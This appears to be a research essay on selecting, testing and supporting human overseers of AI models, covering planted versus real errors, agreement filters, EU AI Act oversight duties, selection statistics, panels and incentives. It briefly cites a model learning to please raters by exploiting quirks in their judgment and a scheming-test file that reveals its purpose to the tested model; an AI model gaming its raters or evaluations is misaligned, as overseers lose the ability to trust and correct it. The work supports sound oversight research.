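A person who plants an error has to think of it first, so planted errors may be the kind that people easily imagine and notice. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to avoid this. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs and wrote an explanation of each as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find, and more serious on average, than the real ones in a comparison set.

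However, a human rater had already caught all the real bugs in that set. It couldn't include errors that nobody had noticed, and there seem to have been many, because the AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Any set of real errors collected by asking people to find them will have this problem. Testers can avoid it by using questions with a separate answer key.

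Mahmud compared real and planted errors in the same 42 hardware designs. The planted errors were small automatic changes, such as a swapped operator, while the real ones came from incorrect code written by a language model. The 12 AI reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted errors and 28 of 504 real ones. They rejected correct designs about equally often in both tests. Mahmud suggests that the real errors were harder to spot because the model's code looked right. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) similarly found that model-generated code can look correct at first glance and that its bugs generally differ from human ones.

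The gap was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested automatic checks on a system that answers questions from a database. Checks that relied on an AI judge led the system to withhold 70 to 90 per cent of the answers with planted errors of the kinds they looked for, but the system withheld only 44 per cent of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. Even the figures for planted errors overstate how well the checks catch errors, because the system was already withholding at least a third of the same answers before the errors were planted.

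Planted errors can be harder to find than real ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), three AI models looked for the causes of faults in data systems. The best model found 43 per cent of the planted causes and 70 per cent of the real ones. The models ranked in the same order on both kinds of fault, and the order matters most when choosing an overseer. But with three models and only ten real incidents, this is weak evidence that a ranking based on planted errors will hold for real ones.

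The reviewers in all three comparisons were AI systems, so nobody knows how large the gap is for people. Until someone measures it, a tester should use the model's own mistakes wherever an answer key exists and report results on planted errors separately. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with planted bugs, explains that natural bugs would have been more realistic but were infeasible to collect at scale.

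### Whether scores carry over to harder tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, give two reasons to expect a strong model's remaining errors to be especially hard to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so the ones left are those that reviewers are most likely to miss. A model can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't make, which reviewers don't think to look for. In their example, an AI doing research writes a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A contractor planting errors would probably not think to include this mistake.

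Nobody can directly measure whether an overseer's performance carries over to a task on which nobody can judge it. A tester can only look for a trend. For example, she could test the same candidates on the errors of a weak, a medium and a strong model in one subject. If the same people do best each time, they will probably also do well with a slightly stronger model. If their ranking changes from model to model, it is a poor guide to how they will do even with the next one.

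The tester needs to choose the harder questions without looking at the candidates' results. Mahmud's hardest set consists of the 22 designs that at least half of the reviewers got wrong. Reviewers averaged 67 per cent accuracy on it, compared with 86 per cent overall. Some of that drop is inevitable because the same results were used to pick the questions and score the reviewers. Mahmud acknowledges this by reserving the set for future models.

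## How raters and overseers are chosen, and what the evidence would change

Developers and researchers who publish how they choose raters seldom report testing whether candidates can catch a stronger model's errors. They usually rely on something easier to check, such as a degree or a worker's record on a recruitment platform.

Every practitioner interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said that choosing between experts, online workers and AI systems was by far the biggest decision in managing raters. Most regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said they lacked the money or time to use them regularly. Two added that AI raters make fewer errors than people but that their errors are harder to explain.

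### Approval rates, agreement and credentials

A platform approval rate is the share of a worker's past submissions that the people who paid for them accepted. Recchia and colleagues required a rate of at least 97 per cent for their study on law, medicine and Lojban. This requirement favours people who finish tasks and follow instructions, but a high rate is weak evidence of good judgement, because researchers normally approve an honest attempt even if the answers are wrong. The participants all met the requirement, and as a group they caught only 37.5 per cent of the model's wrong answers.

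Developers of early language models looked for raters who agreed with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice by judgement, with soft cut-offs of 75 per cent agreement with their labels and a writing score of 6.

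This process selected people who noticed offensive material and shared the researchers' idea of a good answer. That was reasonable for its purpose, since a company can decide what tone its product should have. But the process didn't test whether candidates could find a mistake the researchers had missed.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, describes two standard filters for choosing raters. One selects for consistency by measuring agreement between raters, and the other selects for agreement with experts. Agreement may remain low even after screening.

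Credentials are the usual filter for specialised work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) recruited 52 AI experts to rate how far AI could automate tasks in various jobs. Each was a doctoral student in a relevant field, had a doctorate with relevant expertise, or worked on AI systems in industry. At least two experts rated each task, and further reviews kept the ratings for a task close together. Agreement was still only 0.54 on one question and 0.51 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts may all have been competent, because the questions had no settled answers, but their qualifications did not ensure that they would give the same ratings.

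The test in *SafeTutors* (2026), a project on the safety of AI tutors, is closer to an overseer's job. Some candidates had to separate five sound science questions from five faulty ones, and others had to confirm or reject labels on conversations between students and tutors. The pass mark was 8 out of 10. All three doctoral-level candidates passed, as did 24 of the 33 online workers.

Ten items are too few to measure anybody precisely. A candidate whose true accuracy is 70 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of passing, and one whose true accuracy is 80 per cent has a 32 per cent chance of failing. The test will remove most people who are guessing, since only about 5 per cent of them would pass, but it can't rank the rest.

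Outsiders can't easily tell how the largest developers choose raters now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents for six model families from five companies. A few early projects described how they hired and screened their raters, usually 30 to 40 people, most under 35 and highly educated. In one project, Anthropic deliberately screened loosely, hoping to get diverse opinions. Chalkidis found no such information for recent models, whose training data now comes mostly from other models.

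### Why agreement filters can exclude good overseers

If a developer's labels contain mistakes, a candidate who spots them will lose marks. For example, in a test of 100 comparisons between two answers, a developer might label 80 correctly but prefer a fluent answer with a hidden mistake in the other 20.

Grace is right on 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. Henry is right on 76 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20, because he tends to fall for the same fluent mistakes.

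| | Grace | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 80 |
| Agreement with the developer | 74% | 92% |
| Catches errors the developer missed | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

A cut-off of 75 per cent would exclude Grace, the better rater, and keep Henry.

The filter does less damage if the developer is usually right. If only five labels were wrong and Henry and Grace each kept their habits, both would pass, and Henry would be slightly more accurate overall. But he would still miss four of the five errors that the developer missed, while Grace would catch four or five.

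Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and these are the mistakes that matter most for a strong model. If every rater has passed a test of agreement with the developer, the raters will tend to share the developer's blind spots, and so will the model. As an example of a mistake shared by a whole field, Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. An agreement test marked by leading physicists of the time would have counted against anyone who doubted the aether.

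The same problem affects evaluation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that it is dangerous to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to please those raters, possibly by exploiting quirks in their judgment.

An organisation can keep the useful part of an agreement filter by applying it only to questions with independently established answers, where it tests accuracy. On other questions, the organisation can ask dissenting raters for their reasons before removing any of them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* also mentions proposals to train models on raters' disagreements, which may make the models more robust than training on cleaner data would.

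### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on who may oversee an AI system. Its requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some fall on the company that provides the system and others on the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 deals mostly with design. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Awareness of that bias may not be enough, since physicians trained in AI literacy still did worse when GPT-4o gave them bad advice.

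For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where legislators consider it disproportionate.

Requiring two people to confirm each match lets fewer false matches through but also loses more true ones. The untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study accepted about 20 per cent of the hardest false matches and rejected a third of the true ones. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes, they would both accept about 4 per cent of those false matches and both confirm about 44 per cent of the true ones.

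Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define these terms or set a test, minimum score or hours of training. It also leaves open whether competence means knowing the subject, knowing the system or being able to catch its errors. A hospital could reasonably believe it had complied after appointing a senior radiologist who overrides good advice too readily.

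Trade press coverage suggests that some organisations do much less than that. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

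The amendment also softened a related duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Technical standards could eventually define competence. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, and it concerns quality management. Until more appear, organisations have to decide how to show that an overseer is competent. A record of her catch rate and false override rate would be much better evidence than a job title.

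### How much selection can improve oversight

The benefit of choosing people by a test depends on how well the test predicts their performance and how selective the organisation can be. If both test scores and performance follow bell curves and are linearly related,

average gain in performance = r × average test score of those chosen

Here r is the correlation between the test and performance. The gain and the scores are in standard deviations from the average candidate. The average score of the chosen group is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction chosen. For the top tenth, this is 0.1755 ÷ 0.1, or about 1.755.

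A test with a correlation of 0.25 therefore gains 0.44 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.88. The study on law, medicine and Lojban found a correlation of 0.25 between numeracy and accuracy, though this may not reflect an ability to spot errors. The evidence on traits of people overseeing a stronger language model supports a correlation of about 0.25 at best.

The higher figure is a plausible guess for a direct test on a model's answers. If candidates' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 50 per cent, scores on a test with 20 errors will correlate with those rates at about 0.67. Catching errors in a test isn't quite the same as catching them at work, so suppose the true rates in the two settings correlate at 0.75. Multiplying the two correlations gives about 0.5. Nobody has measured the second correlation for people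 overseeing a stronger model, and if it is really 0.4, the direct test is barely better than the numeracy test.

The table shows how these gains would affect the number of errors left in 1,000 answers from a hypothetical advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time. The figures rest on the assumptions that candidates have an average d′ of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, that everyone uses the best threshold, and that each chosen group performs at its average d′.

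| Who oversees the advisor | Average d′ | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every answer accepted | – | 50 |
| Candidates chosen at random | 1.50 | 48 |
| Top tenth on a test with r = 0.25 | 1.72 | 45 |
| Top tenth on a test with r = 0.5 | 1.94 | 42 |
| Top tenth on a perfect test | 2.38 | 33 |

Selection helps, but even selecting with the better of the two realistic tests removes only about six more errors than hiring at random. That could be well worth paying for if the errors are medical or legal, but less so if they are minor, as in restaurant recommendations.

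### Questionnaires and work samples

Research on older kinds of automation has found stronger correlations between traits and performance. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), prepared for the United States Air Force, combined studies of people working with automated systems such as uncrewed aircraft. Performance correlated at 0.52 with spatial ability and at 0.43 with working memory, the ability to hold and use information in mind. Choosing the top tenth of candidates by spatial ability would raise average performance by about 0.91 standard deviations.

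That result may not help an employer hiring someone to check contracts. Spatial ability helps people keep track of several aircraft, so in those studies it was nearly a domain skill. Tests of memory and attention may carry over better, but Brady and colleagues' studies were about following displays and handling several tasks at once, not judging a persuasive written argument.

Personality predicted performance less well. Conscientiousness correlated with performance at 0.26, but the plausible range was 0.08 to 0.42, so choosing the most conscientious tenth of candidates could raise performance by 0.14 to 0.74 standard deviations. The benefit of conscientiousness also seems to depend on the job, since conscientious people did better on monitoring tasks (a correlation of 0.19) but very slightly worse when they had to do several things at once (−0.07).

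Brady and colleagues blame some of the weak results on very short questionnaires, including one that covers five traits with ten items. If half of the variation in a questionnaire's scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.35 will appear as 0.25. Longer questionnaires would reduce the noise, but a candidate who wants the job can still guess that she should describe herself as careful and fond of thinking.

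A work sample, in which candidates do a small part of the actual job, is harder to fake and can be used without a theory about which trait matters. Brady and colleagues suggest using monitoring and multitasking tests to choose operators because these tests overlap with the work, but they note that little research has linked them directly to performance with autonomous systems.

### A revised procedure

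An organisation could start by requiring enough domain skill to carry out the checks. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a different kind of study, used ten background questions per paper to find raters who could follow videos about scientific papers, instead of selecting by education or other fixed characteristics. A company hiring people to oversee legal answers could similarly ask whether candidates can find a statute and tell a rule from an exception. Among candidates who meet this minimum, it should not rank by knowledge unless they know things that the model doesn't.

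Those who pass would then take a planted-error test like the one on contracts, with the model's own mistakes wherever possible.

The organisation should rank candidates by discrimination, using d′ or a similar measure. It can adjust the threshold afterwards by telling the overseers how accurate the advisor is and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Overseers should be retested with every new model. Each retest should include some of the old model's answers, chosen from ones the overseers haven't seen so that they can't rely on memory. If an overseer does worse only on the new model's errors, those errors are probably harder to see. If she does worse on both models' errors, her work has changed, perhaps because she is tired or has stopped checking.

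Some annotation projects already choose their checkers by performance. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project in which people caption videos with AI help and reviewers correct the captions. Annotators can become reviewers only after three strong batches, about 100 videos, and more senior staff audit a random sample of the reviewers' work. This is a long work sample, but it mostly measures how well people write captions, and a good writer may not be equally good at finding other people's mistakes.

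### Building panels

For important decisions, the organisation can combine the judgments of several overseers. With an advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time, an overseer who catches 60 per cent of errors and overrides 10 per cent of right answers would score 88.5 per cent, worse than accepting every answer. If three such overseers err independently and the majority decides, they will catch 65 per cent of errors and override only 2.8 per cent of right answers. Their joint score will be 95.6 per cent, slightly better than accepting every answer.

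If all three make the same mistakes, the panel scores 88.5 per cent, the same as one person, and costs three times as much. So the three highest scorers don't always make the best panel. Suppose the top scorer catches 60 of 100 errors. A second candidate also catches 60, but only 10 that the top scorer missed. A third catches 40, including 25 that the top scorer missed. The third may be the better addition, as long as she doesn't override many more right answers than the second.

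A majority vote would waste much of what she adds, because the other two members would often outvote her. The organisation could instead send any answer that even one member rejects to a specialist. This works when rejections are rare enough for the specialist to handle.

People are more likely to make different mistakes if they have different training, use different sources and judge separately before they talk. One member of the group could also work without seeing the model's answer. An agreement filter makes the members more alike, and so more likely to make the same mistakes.

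### Cost, gaming and representation

The most obvious objection is that testing takes too much time and money. An organisation hiring ten people from 100 candidates would need about 2,260 hours of the candidates' time if each one judged 194 answers at seven minutes an answer. Testing in two stages would cut this to about 830 hours, if everyone judged 40 answers and only the best 20 people judged the other 154. The shorter first test will wrongly remove a few good candidates, but the organisation needs only ten. It also has to pay experts to prepare the answer key, although it can use the same key for every candidate and for later retests.

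Candidates can also game a test by sharing the questions, learning to recognise clumsily inserted errors, or secretly asking another AI system for help. To make this harder, an organisation can replace questions regularly, use errors that AI systems made on their own, and supervise at least one stage. It can also plant a few errors in ordinary work to help identify people who gamed the test. If the job allows AI tools, the test should too, because using a second model well is then a useful skill.

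The objection about representation is more serious, because many ratings express values as well as facts. There is no answer key for whether a joke is in good taste or how blunt a reply should be. *RLHF Deciphered* cites evidence that deployed language models reflect views closer to those of Western audiences. If a developer uses a demanding test in English to pick raters, they may become even less like the model's users.

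The test should therefore decide only who judges factual correctness. For questions of value, a developer needs people from the groups that the model will affect, and agreement with the developer is a poor reason to include or exclude them. Many tasks involve both facts and values. When a model answers a question about ending medical treatment, tested overseers could judge whether the medical claims are true, while a more representative group judges whether the answer treats the patient with respect. This costs more than having one rater give an overall score, but an overall score doesn't show whether the rater objected to the medical claims or to how the answer treats the patient.

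Traits predict so little that organisations have good reason not to hire overseers by questionnaire. The case for work samples is stronger, even though their correlation of 0.5 is a guess, because an organisation can check it against its own records. To do this, it would hire some people regardless of their score and later compare test results with errors caught at work. It would need about 30 overseers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 120 for one of 0.25. If it hires only top scorers, the correlation will look smaller than it really is.

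An organisation could easily choose overseers for the wrong trait, and attitude to AI is an example. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through, but they also changed more correct labels. A more accurate system would leave fewer errors to catch and more correct labels to change wrongly, so their advantage could disappear.

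### Changing the conditions instead of the people

Even a good overseer can do badly if the job is poorly designed. In the example with an average d′ of 1.5, candidates chosen at random left 48 errors in 1,000 answers when they used the best threshold. If they treated each answer as equally likely to be right or wrong, they would leave about 227, mostly by overriding right answers. Telling them how accurate the advisor is, and getting them to act on it, would prevent far more errors than choosing candidates with the best realistic selection test. Selection is worthwhile mainly after the organisation has got the threshold right.

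Instructions alone may not achieve this, and changing the procedure may work better. In two studies, a change of procedure raised accuracy without the need to find better people. Having a second person settle disagreements raised accuracy on those cases by about 10 percentage points in Berger and colleagues' study, and reading a debate raised accuracy by 17 points in Carro and colleagues' study.

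**Incentives.** Paying overseers can change both their effort and their threshold for disagreeing. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for right answers raised the share of faulty AI answers they overrode from 20 to 42 per cent. If they didn't also override more right answers, their d′ rose by about 0.64, compared with the 0.44 gained from the better test in the example. But if payment only made them more willing to disagree, some or all of the increase in overrides reflects a change in threshold.

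Pay can also discourage people from reporting errors. The raters in *Bias in the Loop* had a weak tendency to report fewer errors when reporting them meant more work. The video project deals with this by paying reviewers $15 for a set of captions that is nearly all correct and up to $35 for one that is mostly wrong. It also penalises reviewers for mistaken corrections.

The penalty matters. Suppose an overseer earns b for each error she catches and loses c for each right answer she rejects. If she thinks an answer has probability q of being wrong, rejecting it pays when q × b is more than (1 − q) × c, which means when

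q > c ÷ (b + c)

If b and c are equal, she should reject an answer only when it is more likely wrong than right, which gives the most correct decisions. If accepting a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the employer can set b at 19 times c, and she should reject any answer with more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. With no penalty, she earns most by rejecting everything.

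Small bonuses may have little effect when errors are rare. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), annotators earned an extra $3 for catching a colleague's mistake, and the colleague lost $3. On the same terms, an overseer who catches three of the five errors in 100 answers would earn an extra $9 for nearly 12 hours of work. Planting errors or paying for a good score over a longer period would let her earn the bonus more often. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier research in which bonuses for reaching a quality threshold were effective across various tasks.

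Feedback helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learn whether an advisor deserved trust, but it didn't make people better calibrated in Cau and Spano's study. An employer with limited expert time should probably use it to show overseers which of the model's answers were wrong and why.

More time helps overseers only if they have a good way to check the advice. The freelancers who researched each of GPT-4's answers did no better than if they had accepted them all. But too little time can undo the benefit of choosing careful people. Brady and colleagues cite a study by Lin in which, under a heavy workload, conscientious people relied less on automation, were less accurate and missed more tasks, possibly because they kept trying to do everything themselves.

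**Authority.** An overseer's judgement has no effect if nobody acts on it. A manager who reverses half of an overseer's rejections at random halves the overseer's catch rate, false override rate and any gain over deference. Reversing the rejections that cause the most delay may do more harm, since those could be the ones about major decisions.

An overseer also needs permission to say she can't judge an answer. Suppose an advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time gives her 40 answers she can't check, and she rejects four because her employer expects a certain number of rejections. On average, she will reject 3.8 right answers and 0.2 wrong ones. She would do better to accept the answers or, if the stakes are high, pass them to somebody who can check them.

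Training takes longer than most AI literacy courses allow. New annotators on the video project usually needed one and a half to three months of paid training before they reached 90 per cent accuracy on exams with new material. They were learning a precise set of labels, which is easier to teach than judging a model that knows more than they do. The project recorded no comparison with people who had less training, so its figures show how long training takes more clearly than how much it helps.

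Working with AI may erode the skills that made someone a good overseer. Chalkidis raises this concern about users in general, who may lose abilities that they hand over to a model. An overseer who catches errors because she knows the answers would then catch fewer of them. If she knows 90 per cent of the answers when she starts and 70 per cent after two years of mostly accepting the model's, the share of its errors that she catches will fall from 90 to 70 per cent, assuming the errors are unrelated to what she knows.

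Her employer might not notice the decline in her skill, because with an advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time, it adds only one error in every 100 answers. Having her answer a few questions each week before she sees the model's answer would reveal the decline and give her some practice. It would also show when she has fallen below the minimum domain skill the job requires, even if her results with the model still look excellent.
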